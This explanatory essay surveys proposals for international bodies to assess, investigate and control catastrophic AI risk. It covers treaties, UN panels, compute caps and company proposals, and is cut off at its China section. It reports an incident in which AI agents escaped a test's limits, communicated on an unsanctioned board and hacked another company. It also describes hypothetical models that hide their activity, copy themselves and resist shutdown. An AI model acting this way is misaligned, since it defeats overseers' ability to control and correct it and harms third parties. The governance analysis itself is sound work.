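# International bodies to study and investigate catastrophic AI risk: how they are proposed, built and judged

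## The danger and the kinds of international body proposed to study it

Catastrophic AI risk is the possibility that artificial intelligence causes harm as severe as mass death, permanent loss of human control or human extinction. Scientists, governments, former heads of state and AI companies have all proposed international bodies to deal with it. Some want a panel to establish how serious the danger is, while others want a team of investigators, an inspectorate or a shared laboratory. A few bodies exist as of December 2026, including a 40-member scientific panel at the United Nations. None can send inspectors or compel a company or government to hand over evidence.

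Most of the worry concerns frontier models, the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. The frontier models of 2023 are now well behind. Training one takes a great deal of compute (computing power, usually counted in arithmetic operations or in chips), and only a few companies, nearly all of them American or Chinese, can pay for it. Even these companies learn what a model can do largely by testing it after training, and the tests miss some capabilities. The UK government's *Frontier AI capabilities and risks discussion paper*, prepared for a summit in 2023, conceded that the capabilities of the day "may be greater than we have been able to assess".

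### Misuse and loss of control

A catastrophe could happen with or without anyone intending it. In misuse, a person sets out to do harm and an AI system helps by doing what they ask. It might give a would-be terrorist with little training working instructions for growing a dangerous virus, or help a criminal gang break into the computers that run a power grid.

Loss of control means that people can no longer direct, correct or stop an AI system. It can happen without anyone intending it. Developers shape a model's behaviour through training and cannot program its aims directly, so a model may end up with aims they did not choose. This is a nuisance in a weak model, but a model good enough at hacking, planning and persuasion might hide what it was doing, copy itself to other machines and keep people from switching it off. A developer can reduce misuse by refusing dangerous requests and vetting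 customers, but neither precaution helps when the problem is the model's own aims.

Testers look for early signs of both dangers. Britain's AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, compares them with PhD-level experts at writing laboratory procedures in chemistry and biology, according to its *Frontier AI Trends Report*. To test for loss of control, it gives models simplified versions of two tasks: speeding up AI research and copying themselves from computer to computer. These tests are only proxies, so success on them does not show that a model could make a pathogen or get past the defences of a real data centre.

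AI companies now use their own models to help build the next ones, which makes both dangers worse and is central to much of the argument in 2026. The AI Security Institute's *Technical primer* describes a possible feedback loop, in which more capable AI does more of the research and the research yields more capable AI. Researchers would call the loop recursive self-improvement if it ran with no human involvement. Hacking or biological skills useful to attackers would then arrive sooner, perhaps before anyone had measured them or built defences. Each generation of models would also have more influence over the next as AI did more of the work.

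That point is still some way off. *Will AI models achieve the ability to improve autonomously?* (Huamani and Ortutay, 2026) reported that Anthropic, the company behind the Claude models, said in September 2026 that Claude leads 26% of its model research and development. "Leads" means that the model completes most of a task from a general instruction, under human supervision. City AM's *Anthropic researcher quits as colleague warns AI could ‘kill all humans’* reported that Evan Hubinger, known for his safety research at Anthropic, told reporters he thought the risk from current models was low. He worried instead about superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people, arising from recursive self-improvement.

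### Why one country cannot deal with it alone

Viruses and cyberattacks can cross borders, and so can AI models. Some developers publish their models' weights, the numbers that make up a trained system. Anyone with suitable hardware can then download and run the model, remove its safeguards and keep it permanently. The AI Security Institute tested the hacking skills of two such open models, GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro, and found that they performed about as well as the best closed models released four to seven months earlier. Through most of 2025 the gap had been six to ten months. So if one country's companies restrict access to a model because it hacks too well, the rest of the world has roughly half a year before open models match it, at least in that skill.

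Britain faced a version of this problem in November 2026, when an attack on its Department for Work and Pensions forced some services offline. The prime minister, Andy Burnham, said the attack's speed and nature suggested the use of AI tools. A week later the authorities had still not identified the attacker, as Jill Lawless wrote in ABC News' *UK's Burnham warns the world is at an AI tipping point* (2026). The harm was far short of mass death, but a government that cannot tell where an attack came from can do little about the attacker with domestic law.

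If a developer loses control of an AI system, people in other countries may be at risk. A system that escaped from a data centre in one country could run on rented machines in a dozen others. People there would also bear the risk that the developer had judged acceptable, and their governments would have had no say over the safety tests. Stricter rules at home do not protect a country from a system developed abroad.

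### Two official and scientific warnings

In May 2023 the Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit in San Francisco, published a one-sentence statement that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority alongside pandemics and nuclear war. Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, two of the most cited researchers in the field, signed it, as did the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic. The statement contains no mechanism, probability or remedy, which is partly why so many people could sign it. It is good evidence of what prominent people believed in 2023, but not of how large the danger is. Some leading researchers, including Yann LeCun, who shared the 2018 Turing Award with Hinton and Bengio, entirely reject the idea that AI poses an existential risk.

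On 29 November 2026 the two directors of the British government's AI Security Institute sent a more recent warning to Prime Minister Andy Burnham, whose office published the letter the next day. The institute dates from 2023 and has about eight times the annual budget of its American counterpart. *Letter to Prime Minister Andy Burnham from AI Security Institute* (de Zoete and Burnikell, 2026) bases its warning on one measured trend and several judgements.

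The measure is how long a hacking task AI can finish on its own, judged by the time the task would take a person. *AI could soon operate without human control, Burnham warns* (Woollacott, 2026) reported that this length had been doubling every eight months. By February 2026 the doubling time had dropped below five months, and the strongest models since then have improved faster still. Over two years, doubling every five months multiplies the length by about 28, compared with 8 for doubling every eight months.

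The directors' judgements go beyond the trend. The Straits Times' *Britain’s Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action* (2026) reports that they wrote that recursive self-improvement "has come a lot closer in recent months", and that today's safety techniques have significant limitations, with no reliable evidence that they will be adequate for much more capable systems. Burnham read their conclusion to a parliamentary committee. The directors think, though they "remain highly uncertain", that if nothing changes, AI may gain abilities faster than people learn to supervise and control it, and that serious harm could follow.

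That sentence gives no date or probability. A trend in hacking tasks, where success is easy to score, does not measure whether a model could escape its operators or would try to. The lack of evidence that safety methods will keep up is a reason to worry, but it does not show that they will fail. In the primer of the same week, the AI Security Institute also warned that the automation of research might slow down as well as speed up. Burnham was much firmer in *We need to draw a line in the sand* (Prime Minister's Office, 2026), where he called the world's position "a dangerous tipping point". He promised to seek a "Manchester Compact" on AI through the G20, the group of large economies that Britain will chair in 2027.

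So the best current official view is that a serious danger is plausible and that nobody can yet say how likely it is. But this is one government's view, and officials in Beijing or Washington have no particular reason to accept a British institute's reading of evidence they have not seen. That is the simplest argument for doing some of this work internationally.

### Four jobs for an international body

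Proposals use similar names for very different institutions, so it helps to go by the work. An international body could do four jobs.

**Assessing evidence** means reviewing existing research and stating what is known, how confidently, and where experts disagree. For example, some studies find that a chatbot helps a novice make a biological weapon, while others, using different models and volunteers, find little effect. A panel would collect these studies, judge their quality and publish a conclusion with a level of confidence. The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change does this for climate research. Reviewers can do much of this work using only published papers.

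**Investigating incidents** means finding the causes of a particular failure or near miss, as air-accident investigators do. In July 2026 several OpenAI agents, AI systems that carry out tasks on their own, got round the limits of a test. They communicated through an unsanctioned message board and hacked Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models and datasets. Chi Onwurah, chair of the British parliament's science committee, described the case in *AI safety and ARIA governance* (House of Commons, 2026), a letter to the minister for AI. She asked what reporting rules applied to such incidents and whether voluntary promises from the companies were still enough. An investigator would want the agents' logs, the design of the test and interviews with the engineers. The companies involved hold this evidence, so published papers are of little use.

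**Verifying compliance** means checking, by inspection or technical means, that a state or company is doing what it agreed to do. It requires an existing agreement that covers something inspectors can count. If several states promised that nobody on their territory would train a model with more than a set amount of compute, inspectors would visit large data centres, count the chips and examine records of how operators had used them. The International Atomic Energy Agency does comparable work with nuclear material.

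**Joint research** means scientists from several countries working on a problem together and sharing the results. A shared laboratory might look for a reliable way to detect when a model is deceiving its testers, then give the method to every government. Supporters often call this a "CERN for AI", after the European particle-physics laboratory near Geneva. It would cost far more than a panel because researchers would need compute and access to strong models. Governments would also have to decide which discoveries were safe to share.

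### How to create a body, and what it can then require

The jobs proposed for these bodies require very different degrees of consent from states. A body can read journals without anyone's permission, but its inspectors can enter a data centre only if the host state agrees. Much of what a body can do therefore depends on its legal form.

A **treaty** is the strongest form. States that ratify it take on obligations in international law, which can include reporting, payment and inspection. They then pass domestic laws that bind their companies, which matters for AI because companies hold most of the evidence. In September 2026 Darren Jones, a former chief secretary to the British prime minister, called for a multinational treaty on superintelligence in a letter to Burnham and the heads of the UN and the OECD, City AM reported. But a treaty binds only the states that join, and most treaties let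 them leave. A treaty can also take decades to enter into force after negotiators finish the text. The treaty banning all nuclear test explosions opened for signature in 1996 and is still not in force, because 44 named states must ratify it and several, including the United States and China, have not.

The **UN General Assembly** can create a body by resolution. The UN Charter gives it this power and control of the UN's budget, so a vote is enough to set up a panel, fix its size and pay for its staff. The Assembly created the UN Scientific Panel this way in 2025. No single country can veto the decision, and the resulting body can claim to speak for nearly all states. But the Assembly can only make recommendations to governments, so they are free to refuse its requests for data. The Security Council can issue binding orders, but any of its five permanent members, which include the United States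 and China, can block one.

**A few states** can set up a body by themselves. They may sign a binding treaty, as twelve European countries did to found CERN, or a declaration or memorandum with no legal force. Small groups move quickly and can share things they would not show to everyone. But members can hold only one another to what they have accepted, so a group without China or the United States has no authority over the laboratories there. The Manchester Compact would probably be a declaration, since the G20 has no founding treaty and its leaders' statements are political promises.

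**Private initiative** needs no state involvement. Scientists, foundations or companies can convene a panel within weeks, and experts from rival countries can meet when their governments will not. But a private body cannot require anything of a state, and it can see inside a company only on the company's terms. In a recent report commissioned by Anthropic, the independent evaluator METR estimated how much AI was accelerating the company's own progress. *Confronting the Limits of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Salvaggio, 2026) reports that METR attributed 80% of the recent acceleration to AI help with writing code, "with substantial uncertainty". Anthropic, which was days from selling shares to the public, redacted the evidence METR had found most useful, on the ground that it might help competitors. That reason may well have been sound, but readers outside the company cannot check it.

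### Dates

- **December 2018:** Canada and France announce plans for an International Panel on AI.
- **June 2020:** Fifteen founding members launch the Global Partnership on AI.
- **May 2023:** The Center for AI Safety publishes the statement on extinction risk.
- **November 2023:** Britain hosts the first AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park.
- **January 2025:** Yoshua Bengio and colleagues publish the first International AI Safety Report.
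- **August 2025:** The UN General Assembly establishes the UN Scientific Panel and the Global Dialogue.
- **February 2026:** The General Assembly appoints the panel's 40 members.
- **July 2026:** The Global Dialogue meets for the first time, in Geneva.
- **July 2026:** OpenAI agents escape a test and hack Hugging Face.
- **30 November 2026:** Burnham publishes the AI Security Institute's letter and proposes the Manchester Compact.

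## Deciding what the body should do

Governments have to decide what a body will do before they can sensibly argue about its seats, budget or headquarters, and most proposals combine several jobs. *International Institutions for Advanced AI* (Ho, Barnhart and colleagues, 2023) separates these jobs into four institutional models. It examines which problem each model could solve and what would get in its way, but does not recommend the four as a package. Its eleven authors, including Yoshua Bengio, worked at Google DeepMind, OpenAI and several universities.

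### Four models from 2023

A **Commission on Frontier AI** would assess evidence to reduce disagreement about the risks. Experts differ even on whether advanced AI could cause human extinction, and governments that see a danger differently will struggle to act on it together. They also cannot wait to see who is right, because some precautions have to be taken before the harm occurs. Ho and colleagues thought a commission worthwhile in most circumstances, but they doubted that one with members from every region would reach a real consensus. They suggested that less formal panels might keep up with developments in AI better.

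An **Advanced AI Governance Organization** would write safety standards, help states adopt them and perhaps check that they had. Standards and advice may be enough where national rules merely differ, but somebody has to check compliance where states gain by undercutting one another. These checks vary in strength. States can report on themselves, as they do under the Paris climate agreement. Auditors can examine each country's laws and enforcement, as the International Civil Aviation Organization does for air safety. Inspectors can also visit data centres, though this is the hardest check to get states to accept. An advantage of the aviation model is that states refuse flights from countries without certification, and they could refuse AI imports in the same way. A reluctant government would then be under pressure to comply, without forced inspections, because its country's AI companies would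 lose foreign customers.

A **Frontier AI Collaborative** would give countries access to AI that they cannot afford to build. It would buy or fund suitable systems, much as the vaccine alliance Gavi does with vaccines for poor countries. This could reduce catastrophic risk indirectly. Countries could get access in return for accepting safety rules, and defenders could use strong models held by a neutral body to find weaknesses in power grids before attackers do. But any model capable of finding those weaknesses could also be misused, and the Collaborative would make such models more widely available.

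An **AI Safety Project** would do joint research with its own compute and engineers and access to companies' models. Everyone benefits from safety research whoever pays for it, so each country and company is tempted to let others pay. A shared laboratory would spread the cost. But it might draw researchers away from the companies where they would see the newest systems, and those companies may not want to let in outsiders who could copy their models.

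Investigating incidents is not the main job of any of the four. This gap was easy to overlook in 2023, when there was little to investigate, but it has been more serious since July 2026, when OpenAI's agents got out of a test and hacked another company.

### A new agency, by treaty or by coalition

The Elders, a group of former heads of state and senior UN officials founded by Nelson Mandela, called for an international AI safety agency in May 2023. They proposed that one or more countries ask, through the UN General Assembly, for the International Law Commission, the UN's standing group of legal experts, to draft a treaty creating the agency. They modeled their proposal on the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty and the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), but did not say whether the new agency could enter a laboratory or stop a training run.

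The route is slow, and nobody has yet begun it for AI. In 1989 the General Assembly asked the same Commission to consider a permanent criminal court. The Commission finished its draft in 1994, and the court's treaty took effect in 2002, thirteen years after the request, which is a long time in AI.

Mary Robinson, a former president of Ireland who then chaired the group, repeated the call after the 2024 Seoul summit and complained that companies' and governments' promises remained voluntary. In their current programme, *Artificial Intelligence*, the Elders urge governments to work towards a "global norm-setting body". This is a smaller request, because a body can set norms without any power to check whether they are followed. In a declaration with Bengio, the Elders also wanted AI safety to cover social, political and economic effects. This wider scope would interest more countries, since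 most have no frontier laboratory, but it would leave the agency less time for catastrophic risks.

*How to Govern the Existential Risk of AI* (Robinson and Üzümcü, 2026) treats AI, like nuclear weapons and infectious diseases, as a global risk that governments can manage. Ahmet Üzümcü used to run the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons, which may be a better guide for AI than the International Atomic Energy Agency. The chemical weapons body monitors many chemicals that ordinary companies make for ordinary purposes, and its inspectors visit private factories.

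In *We can't wait for an AI crisis before taking action* (2026), Simon Chesterman, a law professor in Singapore, and Wendy Hall, a British computer scientist, propose a more modest agency. Both were involved in the UN's AI advisory body. Their International AI Agency would keep a shared evidence base, support common standards for testing and incident reporting, and help governments build expertise, but it would not license every model. Countries such as Britain, France, India, Japan and Singapore could start it without waiting for a universal treaty, and the United States and China could join later.

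Chesterman and Hall defend this order by arguing that the main conflict is between governments and private companies, with rivalry between East and West coming second. A coalition without the two largest AI powers could still usefully collect incident reports or agree on test methods, but it could not limit what American and Chinese companies train, which is the part of the problem most directly connected with loss of control.

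### Limits on training

The most drastic proposal is to let only one laboratory in the world develop the most advanced AI. In 2023 Jason Hausenloy, Andrea Miotti and Claire Dennis described such a laboratory, the Multinational AGI Consortium, or MAGIC ("AGI" is artificial general intelligence, AI that can do most of what people can). Its member states would ban advanced AI development everywhere else and share the benefits of MAGIC's work, while companies could still build narrower systems.

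The ban needs a threshold that inspectors can measure, and the usual choice is training compute. *International Agreements on AI Safety* (Scholefield, Martin and Barten, 2025), a review of the proposals, found that a version of MAGIC by Miotti and Akash Wasil set the threshold at 10²⁴ operations. Outside estimates put the training compute of GPT-4, which OpenAI released in 2023, at about twenty times that. MAGIC would therefore have to close down or absorb an existing industry, and its designers openly set aside whether this was politically feasible.

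Supporters of MAGIC argue that a race makes everyone cut corners, and that one secure site is easier to guard than a dozen competing ones. But if that site failed, no laboratory of similar strength would exist to notice or respond. Whoever governed the site would also hold extraordinary power. The argument for MAGIC is strongest if loss of control is likely and nobody knows how to prevent it. If ordinary safety work is enough, these risks are far too great to justify the project.

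The line itself has cruder problems. The proposals that Scholefield and colleagues reviewed would start international regulation at anywhere from 10²¹ to 10²⁵ operations, a ten-thousandfold range. Researchers also disagree about whether to count only the first, largest stage of training or to include later stages and everyday running. The effect of any line also changes over time, because training gets cheaper. Ho and colleagues cited estimates that the cost of training a model to a fixed standard falls about tenfold every two years. At that rate, a $100 million project would cost $1 million four years later. Part of the saving comes from better algorithms, which let a developer reach the same ability with fewer operations and so stay under the line. The rest comes from cheaper chips, which let more people afford enough operations to reach it.

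*Framework Convention on Global AI Challenges* (2024), by Duncan Cass-Beggs and colleagues, proposes a middle course between freedom and monopoly, with restrictions that increase with risk. Low-risk AI would need no international rules, higher-risk AI would need a licence, and only a joint international laboratory could build very high-risk systems. Nobody could build AI that posed an extreme risk until adequate safety measures existed. Besides the laboratory, the convention would have a political council, a scientific commission, a standards agency and a means of settling disputes. Together they would do nearly every job proposed for an international AI body, and countries would have to agree on where each risk tier begins.

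### A pause that depends on evidence

Scholefield and colleagues proposed a treaty under which developers above a compute threshold would face audits of their models, information security and management. An international network of AI safety institutes would oversee the audits from the start, but could pause development only if it found the risk unacceptable.

The condition is meant to make the treaty easier for governments to accept. Campaigners have asked for an immediate global pause, but according to an article in TIME on the conditional treaty, many people find this politically unpalatable because human-level AI may still be a long way off. A government that shares this view has little to lose by signing a conditional treaty, since the pause never comes if it is right. Governments that expect danger soon also have a reason to sign, because the agreement to pause would already be in place.

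The outcome then depends on who decides whether the condition has been met, and on what evidence. Scholefield and colleagues set out two views. Luca Righetti, a researcher on AI testing, points out that a model unable to answer difficult questions about biology probably cannot help much with a weapon, but one that can answer them is not necessarily dangerous. Righetti would therefore design tests that could persuade a sceptical official, such as a randomised trial of whether novices can make a weapon with a model's help. Miotti and Wasil would require developers to produce positive evidence of safety.

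These rules give opposite answers when the evidence is unclear. Under Righetti's approach, training continues until somebody shows danger, while under the other it stops until somebody shows safety. The evidence is usually unclear, and Britain's AI Security Institute has acknowledged that tests cannot certify a system as safe. If a treaty left the burden of proof vague, the government most willing to argue would make the decision, so the drafters would have to settle the burden of proof before the compute figure. Miotti (2026) has since dropped conditions altogether, calling in *Governments Must Prohibit Superintelligent AI While We Still Can* for a ban without waiting for "another warning shot".

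More than 200 prominent people, including Nobel laureates and former heads of state, launched the Global Call for AI Red Lines in September 2025 as world leaders gathered at the UN. They asked governments to agree by the end of 2026 on clear and verifiable prohibitions, with strong enforcement. They suggested bans on giving AI control of nuclear weapons and on building systems that copy themselves without permission, among others.

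Prohibitions of this kind are easier to explain than a limit on the number of operations, and a state can accept one without giving up a whole industry. Some are much harder to check, because an inspector can count chips but would need to test a model closely to learn whether it could copy itself. The campaign also left open which body would do the checking.

Governments have not reached such an agreement, and less than four weeks of the year remain. UN officials are still asking for one. *UN rights chief calls for international red lines on AI* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that Volker Türk asked the Human Rights Council for one in September. *UN chief urges nations to establish AI safety safeguards within a year* (Euronews, 2026) reports that on 24 November the secretary-general gave countries another twelve months.

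### OpenAI's changing proposal

In February 2026, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, told a summit in India that the world may need "something like an IAEA" that could react quickly, as Outlook India's *AI Impact Summit 2026* (2026) reported. On 13 May, hours before President Trump met President Xi in Beijing, OpenAI's head of global affairs, Chris Lehane, told reporters that the company would support a US-led body with China as a member. According to Claims Journal's *OpenAI Floats Idea of Global AI Governance Body With US, China* (2026), the body could set safety standards, as the IAEA does, and governments could build it by connecting the American Center for AI Standards and Innovation with similar institutes abroad.

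Lehane was answering a question at a briefing, so the idea had no written text or list of powers. White House officials had already indicated that they would reject worldwide governance of AI. Linking existing institutes is still a practical place to start, because their staff already test models.

The emphasis had changed by the summer, when Altman pitched a standards forum to G7 leaders in June and described it in the *Financial Times* in early July. The forum would set standards, analyse risks and make AI available to countries and companies that followed the rules. SiliconANGLE (2026) reported that it could also act as a check on the laboratories and on the commercial pressure to race. *The US is advancing AI safety through state and federal action* (Lehane, 2026) presented the forum as part of a framework built on democratic values and did not mention China.

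The forum's role depends on whether China joins. If it does, the forum might help China and the United States check each other. Otherwise, the members would mainly be setting terms for their customers. That could still improve safety among members, but Beijing would have good reason to see it as a way to preserve an American lead.

Others have tried to strengthen the idea. Demis Hassabis, head of Google DeepMind, proposed a US-led body that would see new models 30 days before launch and could coordinate a slowdown if it found major risks, according to Semafor's *DeepMind’s Hassabis calls for AI oversight* (2026). Brookings' *G7 should accept AI standards offer, but make it enforceable* (2026) proposed that governments and civil society help write the standards. Chesterman and Hall objected that Altman had left out the UN, where every country has a seat. On 30 November Altman and OpenAI's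 president, Greg Brockman, went further and urged AI companies to agree on limits to how capable superintelligence becomes, with safeguards before each increase in capability, according to Constantin's *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* (2026). That resembles a conditional treaty between companies, and somebody outside them would need to judge when each safeguard was good enough.

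### The proposals side by side

| Proposal | Job | Power over states | Members | Evidence needed | Precedent claimed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Commission (Ho and colleagues) | Assess evidence | None | States from every region, with scientists leading the work | Published research | Climate panel |
| Governance organisation (Ho and colleagues) | Set standards, perhaps verify | From self-reporting to inspection | All states, or frontier states first | National laws, perhaps data-centre records | Civil aviation agency, IAEA |
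| Collaborative (Ho and colleagues) | Provide access to AI | Can withhold access | States and companies | Users' needs and each model's risks | Gavi |
| Safety project (Ho and colleagues) | Joint research | None | Concerned states and companies first, more later | Access to models | CERN |
| AI safety agency (The Elders, 2023) | Oversee AI safety | Treaty duties, still undefined | All UN members | Not specified | Non-Proliferation Treaty, IAEA |
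| International AI Agency (Chesterman and Hall) | Share evidence, support standards | Little at first | Willing states, then others | Test results and incident reports | Network of AI institutes |
| MAGIC | Build advanced AI and bar others from doing so | Near-total above the compute cap | Every state able to train large models | Records from all large data centres | None close; a failed 1946 atomic plan is nearest |
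| Conditional treaty (Scholefield and colleagues) | Audit, and pause if necessary | Can halt training | States that sign, through their institutes | Tests, security and management audits | Compute thresholds in EU and US rules |
| Red lines | Ban particular uses and behaviours | Depends on the treaty | All states | Proof that someone crossed a line | Cold War arms treaties |
| OpenAI, May 2026 | Set safety standards | Not specified | US-led, with China | Tests by national institutes | IAEA |

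### Whether the precedents fit

Politicians and executives often pick an existing institution to copy before deciding what the new body should do. In 2023 Rishi Sunak, then Britain's prime minister, wanted an AI body like CERN, while Altman preferred one like the IAEA, according to *Global AI Governance and the United Nations*. CERN and the IAEA each worked for reasons that may not apply to AI.

The climate panel reviews an enormous public literature. Ho and colleagues noted that 234 scientists from 66 states drew on 14,000 papers to write a recent assessment. Research on the dangers of advanced AI is thinner, and without a mature discipline to rely on, experts are more exposed to pressure from the governments that nominate them. AI also changes faster. A frontier model is out of date after a year, while the physics of carbon dioxide stays the same from one climate report to the next. In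 June 2026 the UN Scientific Panel warned that AI was outpacing scientific understanding, according to UN India's *From AI to ‘killer robots’*.

Defenders can reply that climate science was also unsettled when governments founded the panel in 1988. Its first report, two years later, said that the warming so far might be natural and that clear proof would probably take a decade or more. A panel can be useful well before consensus by showing which disagreements matter and what research would resolve them. This is a good answer to the complaint about unsettled science, but it does less to address access, because companies own frontier models and decide who may study them, whereas nobody owns the atmosphere.

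The atomic agency could monitor enriched uranium and plutonium because a bomb needs one or the other, both are difficult to make, and physics determines roughly how much is enough. AI's nearest equivalent is the advanced chip. Chips come through a concentrated supply chain, and inspectors could count them. But the same chips also run shopping websites and hospital software, and once a model has been trained, a thief can copy it, which is impossible with uranium. The amount of computing power that matters also changes, and some researchers think a compute threshold would need revising every couple of months.

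Chatham House's *The nuclear governance model won’t work for AI* (2023) also objected that catastrophic AI risk has not been demonstrated as nuclear danger was. Nuclear weapons posed a known and measurable danger after Hiroshima and Nagasaki, and fear of nuclear war pushed governments to found the IAEA. A post on Völkerrechtsblog, an international-law site, defends the comparison by arguing that states created the IAEA when a technology outgrew national regulation, and that AI has now done the same. Robinson likewise compared the present to 1945. Fear may also push governments to act without a comparable disaster. Claims Journal reported that by May 2026, Anthropic's warning about the hacking abilities of its Mythos model had shaken American AI policy, and officials were considering a regular channel with China.

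A worse problem, which the defenders rarely mention, is that the Non-Proliferation Treaty requires inspections in states without nuclear weapons but lets the five recognised nuclear powers choose what to open to inspectors. An AI agency built on the same lines could inspect Norway and Brazil while leaving alone the leading laboratories in California and China, where the danger of losing control of AI is greatest.

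The Baruch Plan of 1946, which MAGIC most resembles, did cover the leaders. It would have created an Atomic Development Authority to own or control all dangerous nuclear work. The United States would give up its bombs only once the controls were running, the Soviet Union wanted disarmament first, and the plan failed. A single AI laboratory would face the same dispute over who stops first.

CERN's work had little military significance. Its founding agreement rules out work for military purposes and requires the laboratory to make its results available. Its members also needed one another, because no European country wanted to pay for the largest particle accelerators alone. Frontier AI, by contrast, has obvious military uses, and private companies already own larger computing systems than most governments would buy. A joint AI laboratory would start behind these companies and depend on their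 goodwill.

Ho and colleagues gave a partial answer, which is that much safety research does not need the newest model. Researchers can develop tests using the same online access as customers, and can study the inner workings of older models, whose secrets matter less. This answer has become stronger since 2023 because researchers can download open models that are only months behind the best closed ones, at least at hacking. A CERN for safety research therefore looks feasible on a modest scale, but one that built the world's most powerful AI would have the military stakes that the original CERN avoided.

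### Matching the body to the gap

Suppose the US and Chinese governments received a careful report on loss of control of AI tomorrow and believed it. Their response would show whether they had been lacking convincing evidence or something else.

1. If they changed their policies, they had lacked **knowledge**. They needed a panel to assess the research or a laboratory to produce more of it. Where the facts lay inside one company, they needed investigators with access to its records.
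2. If each would accept limits but only with proof that the other was keeping them, they lacked **trust**. A body that verifies compliance can help, once there is a rule precise enough to check.
3. If they already had rules and could see who was breaking them, but nothing followed, they lacked **enforcement**. They needed a body or coalition that could withhold something valuable, such as chips, customers or access to models, or national laws with real penalties.

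A panel cannot make rivals trust each other. They may agree with everything in an alarming report and still keep racing, because it gives each a better idea of what the other might gain. Waiting for the panel's next report also gives both a respectable reason to delay action.

Inspectors do little to make up for a lack of knowledge, because they check whatever they can measure. If governments set a compute cap before they understood which models were dangerous, they might stop harmless projects and miss a dangerous one that was smaller but better designed. A clean inspection would then give people false reassurance.

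Countries are more likely to cheat on a ban if no one inspects them. The Biological Weapons Convention took effect in 1975 with no body to verify compliance, and the Soviet Union, which had helped negotiate it, secretly ran a vast germ-weapons programme for years afterwards. Inspection can also fail to stop violations if no one enforces the rules. Chatham House credited the IAEA with helping to reverse most of the violations it found, but North Korea was an exception. It built nuclear weapons even though inspectors had found discrepancies in its nuclear accounts.

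The gap can differ from one danger to another. On AI-assisted hacking, governments already have evidence from a measured trend and real attacks, so another assessment would probably add less than rules on releasing the most capable models, with some way to check compliance. On loss of control, even the directors of Britain's AI Security Institute remain highly uncertain, and a panel or a shared laboratory could still change minds.

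## Finding out what each government and company wants

Any of these bodies would depend mainly on the American and Chinese companies that hold the evidence, and on the two governments that regulate them. Other governments can offer money, expertise and votes. In 2025 and 2026, nearly all of them said what they wanted, and some then acted differently.

### United States

On 24 September 2025 Michael Kratsios, President Trump's science and technology adviser, told the UN Security Council that the United States rejected international control of AI. The UN's press summary says the American speaker rejected "centralized control in global governance of AI", but *UN Addresses the Promise and Perils of AI* (Klare, 2025) gives the phrase as "centralized control and global governance of AI". The UN's wording leaves open the possibility of global governance without a central authority, which Klare's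 wording rules out.

Later statements fit the second version. The White House's *U.S. Promotes AI Adoption, Sovereignty, and Exports at India AI Impact Summit* (2026) listed "the rejection of global governance" among the themes of Kratsios's speech in New Delhi that February. Stan's *The US will ask the G20 not to build anything* (2026) reports that American officials went further in September 2026 and asked the G20 to create no new institutions for governing AI. They instead offered G20 members the US Commerce Department's *The AI Prosperity Compact* (2026), which has a blank for the country's name, commits that country to train workers "on a voluntary basis", and contains nothing on catastrophic risk.

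This policy opposes international control, but the same administration has controlled AI quite forcefully at home. In June 2026 it effectively took two Anthropic models, Mythos 5 and Fable 5, off the market by applying export controls, as Fortune (2026) reported, and worked with the company on security before letting them back. In August it decided not to publish the framework it uses to review new models. Chris McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations, an American think tank, objected to "secret, voluntary rules" for such an important technology. An international assessor would have the same complaint, since it could not tell what American officials had tested or found.

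The White House Accord on Super Intelligence is the most public part of the American approach. ("Super intelligence" is the administration's official term for all AI.) Trump signed it on 29 September 2026 with executives from Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, describes four layers of control:

1. The company monitors what its models can do and whether they behave as intended, during training as well as after release.
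2. An internal team checks that the monitoring works.
3. An independent outside auditor checks it again.
4. A committee of independent directors receives the reports and makes sure that somebody fixes the problems.

Trump called the accord "morally binding", but it creates no legal duties, though its text mentions that laws might follow. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) reports that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called it only "a start", while David Sacks, who advises Trump on AI, treated it as the companies' acceptance of responsibility. *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* (Stan, 2026) reports the deadlines that resulted from the companies' meeting with Trump's AI task force in early December. The companies are to hire their auditors by 31 December, with control standards and board reviews to follow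 in January.

If the companies meet these deadlines, auditors will soon have findings on most of the leading American developers. Those findings would be very useful to an international body, but each company hires its own auditor, the reports go to the company's own board, and foreign governments have no right to see them.

The United States has also built its own international group, Pax Silica, which the State Department launched in December 2025 to secure supplies of chips, minerals and other things that AI needs. *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide* (Tanner, Kerry and colleagues, 2026) counts 24 signatories after the EU, Germany and the Netherlands joined at a June summit. The founding declaration is nonbinding. The State Department has offered grants of $1 million to $50 million for a system to certify and trace shipments of chips and minerals, starting with Panama's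 ports. The system is meant to speed up trade, but its records could also help someone count chips under a future agreement.

Tanner and colleagues summarise a July forum where experts doubted that Pax Silica had much to offer without a public plan and thought its funding was small for its ambitions. After the US government's hold on Fable 5, many signatories mainly wanted reassurance that they would keep their access to American models. The United States runs Pax Silica, and these signatories see membership partly as protection against an American cutoff.

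The United States has the most to lose from any limit on training. The UN Scientific Panel's first report estimated that about 75% of the computing power in the world's 500 largest AI supercomputers is there, and about 15% is in China. In return, the United States could learn what Chinese laboratories are doing and gain some protection from their accidents. That makes a direct arrangement with China more attractive to Washington than a universal body, and US actions are consistent with this. Trump agreed with President Xi in September to set up a channel on AI safety, according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel*. In November, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said the two leaders had agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*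 (2026).

On the same November trip, Trump again opposed global regulation, according to EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026). The administration would therefore probably accept a bilateral channel, voluntary technical standards like its own, and perhaps an exchange of incident reports. It would almost certainly refuse a UN agency with powers over American companies.

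### China

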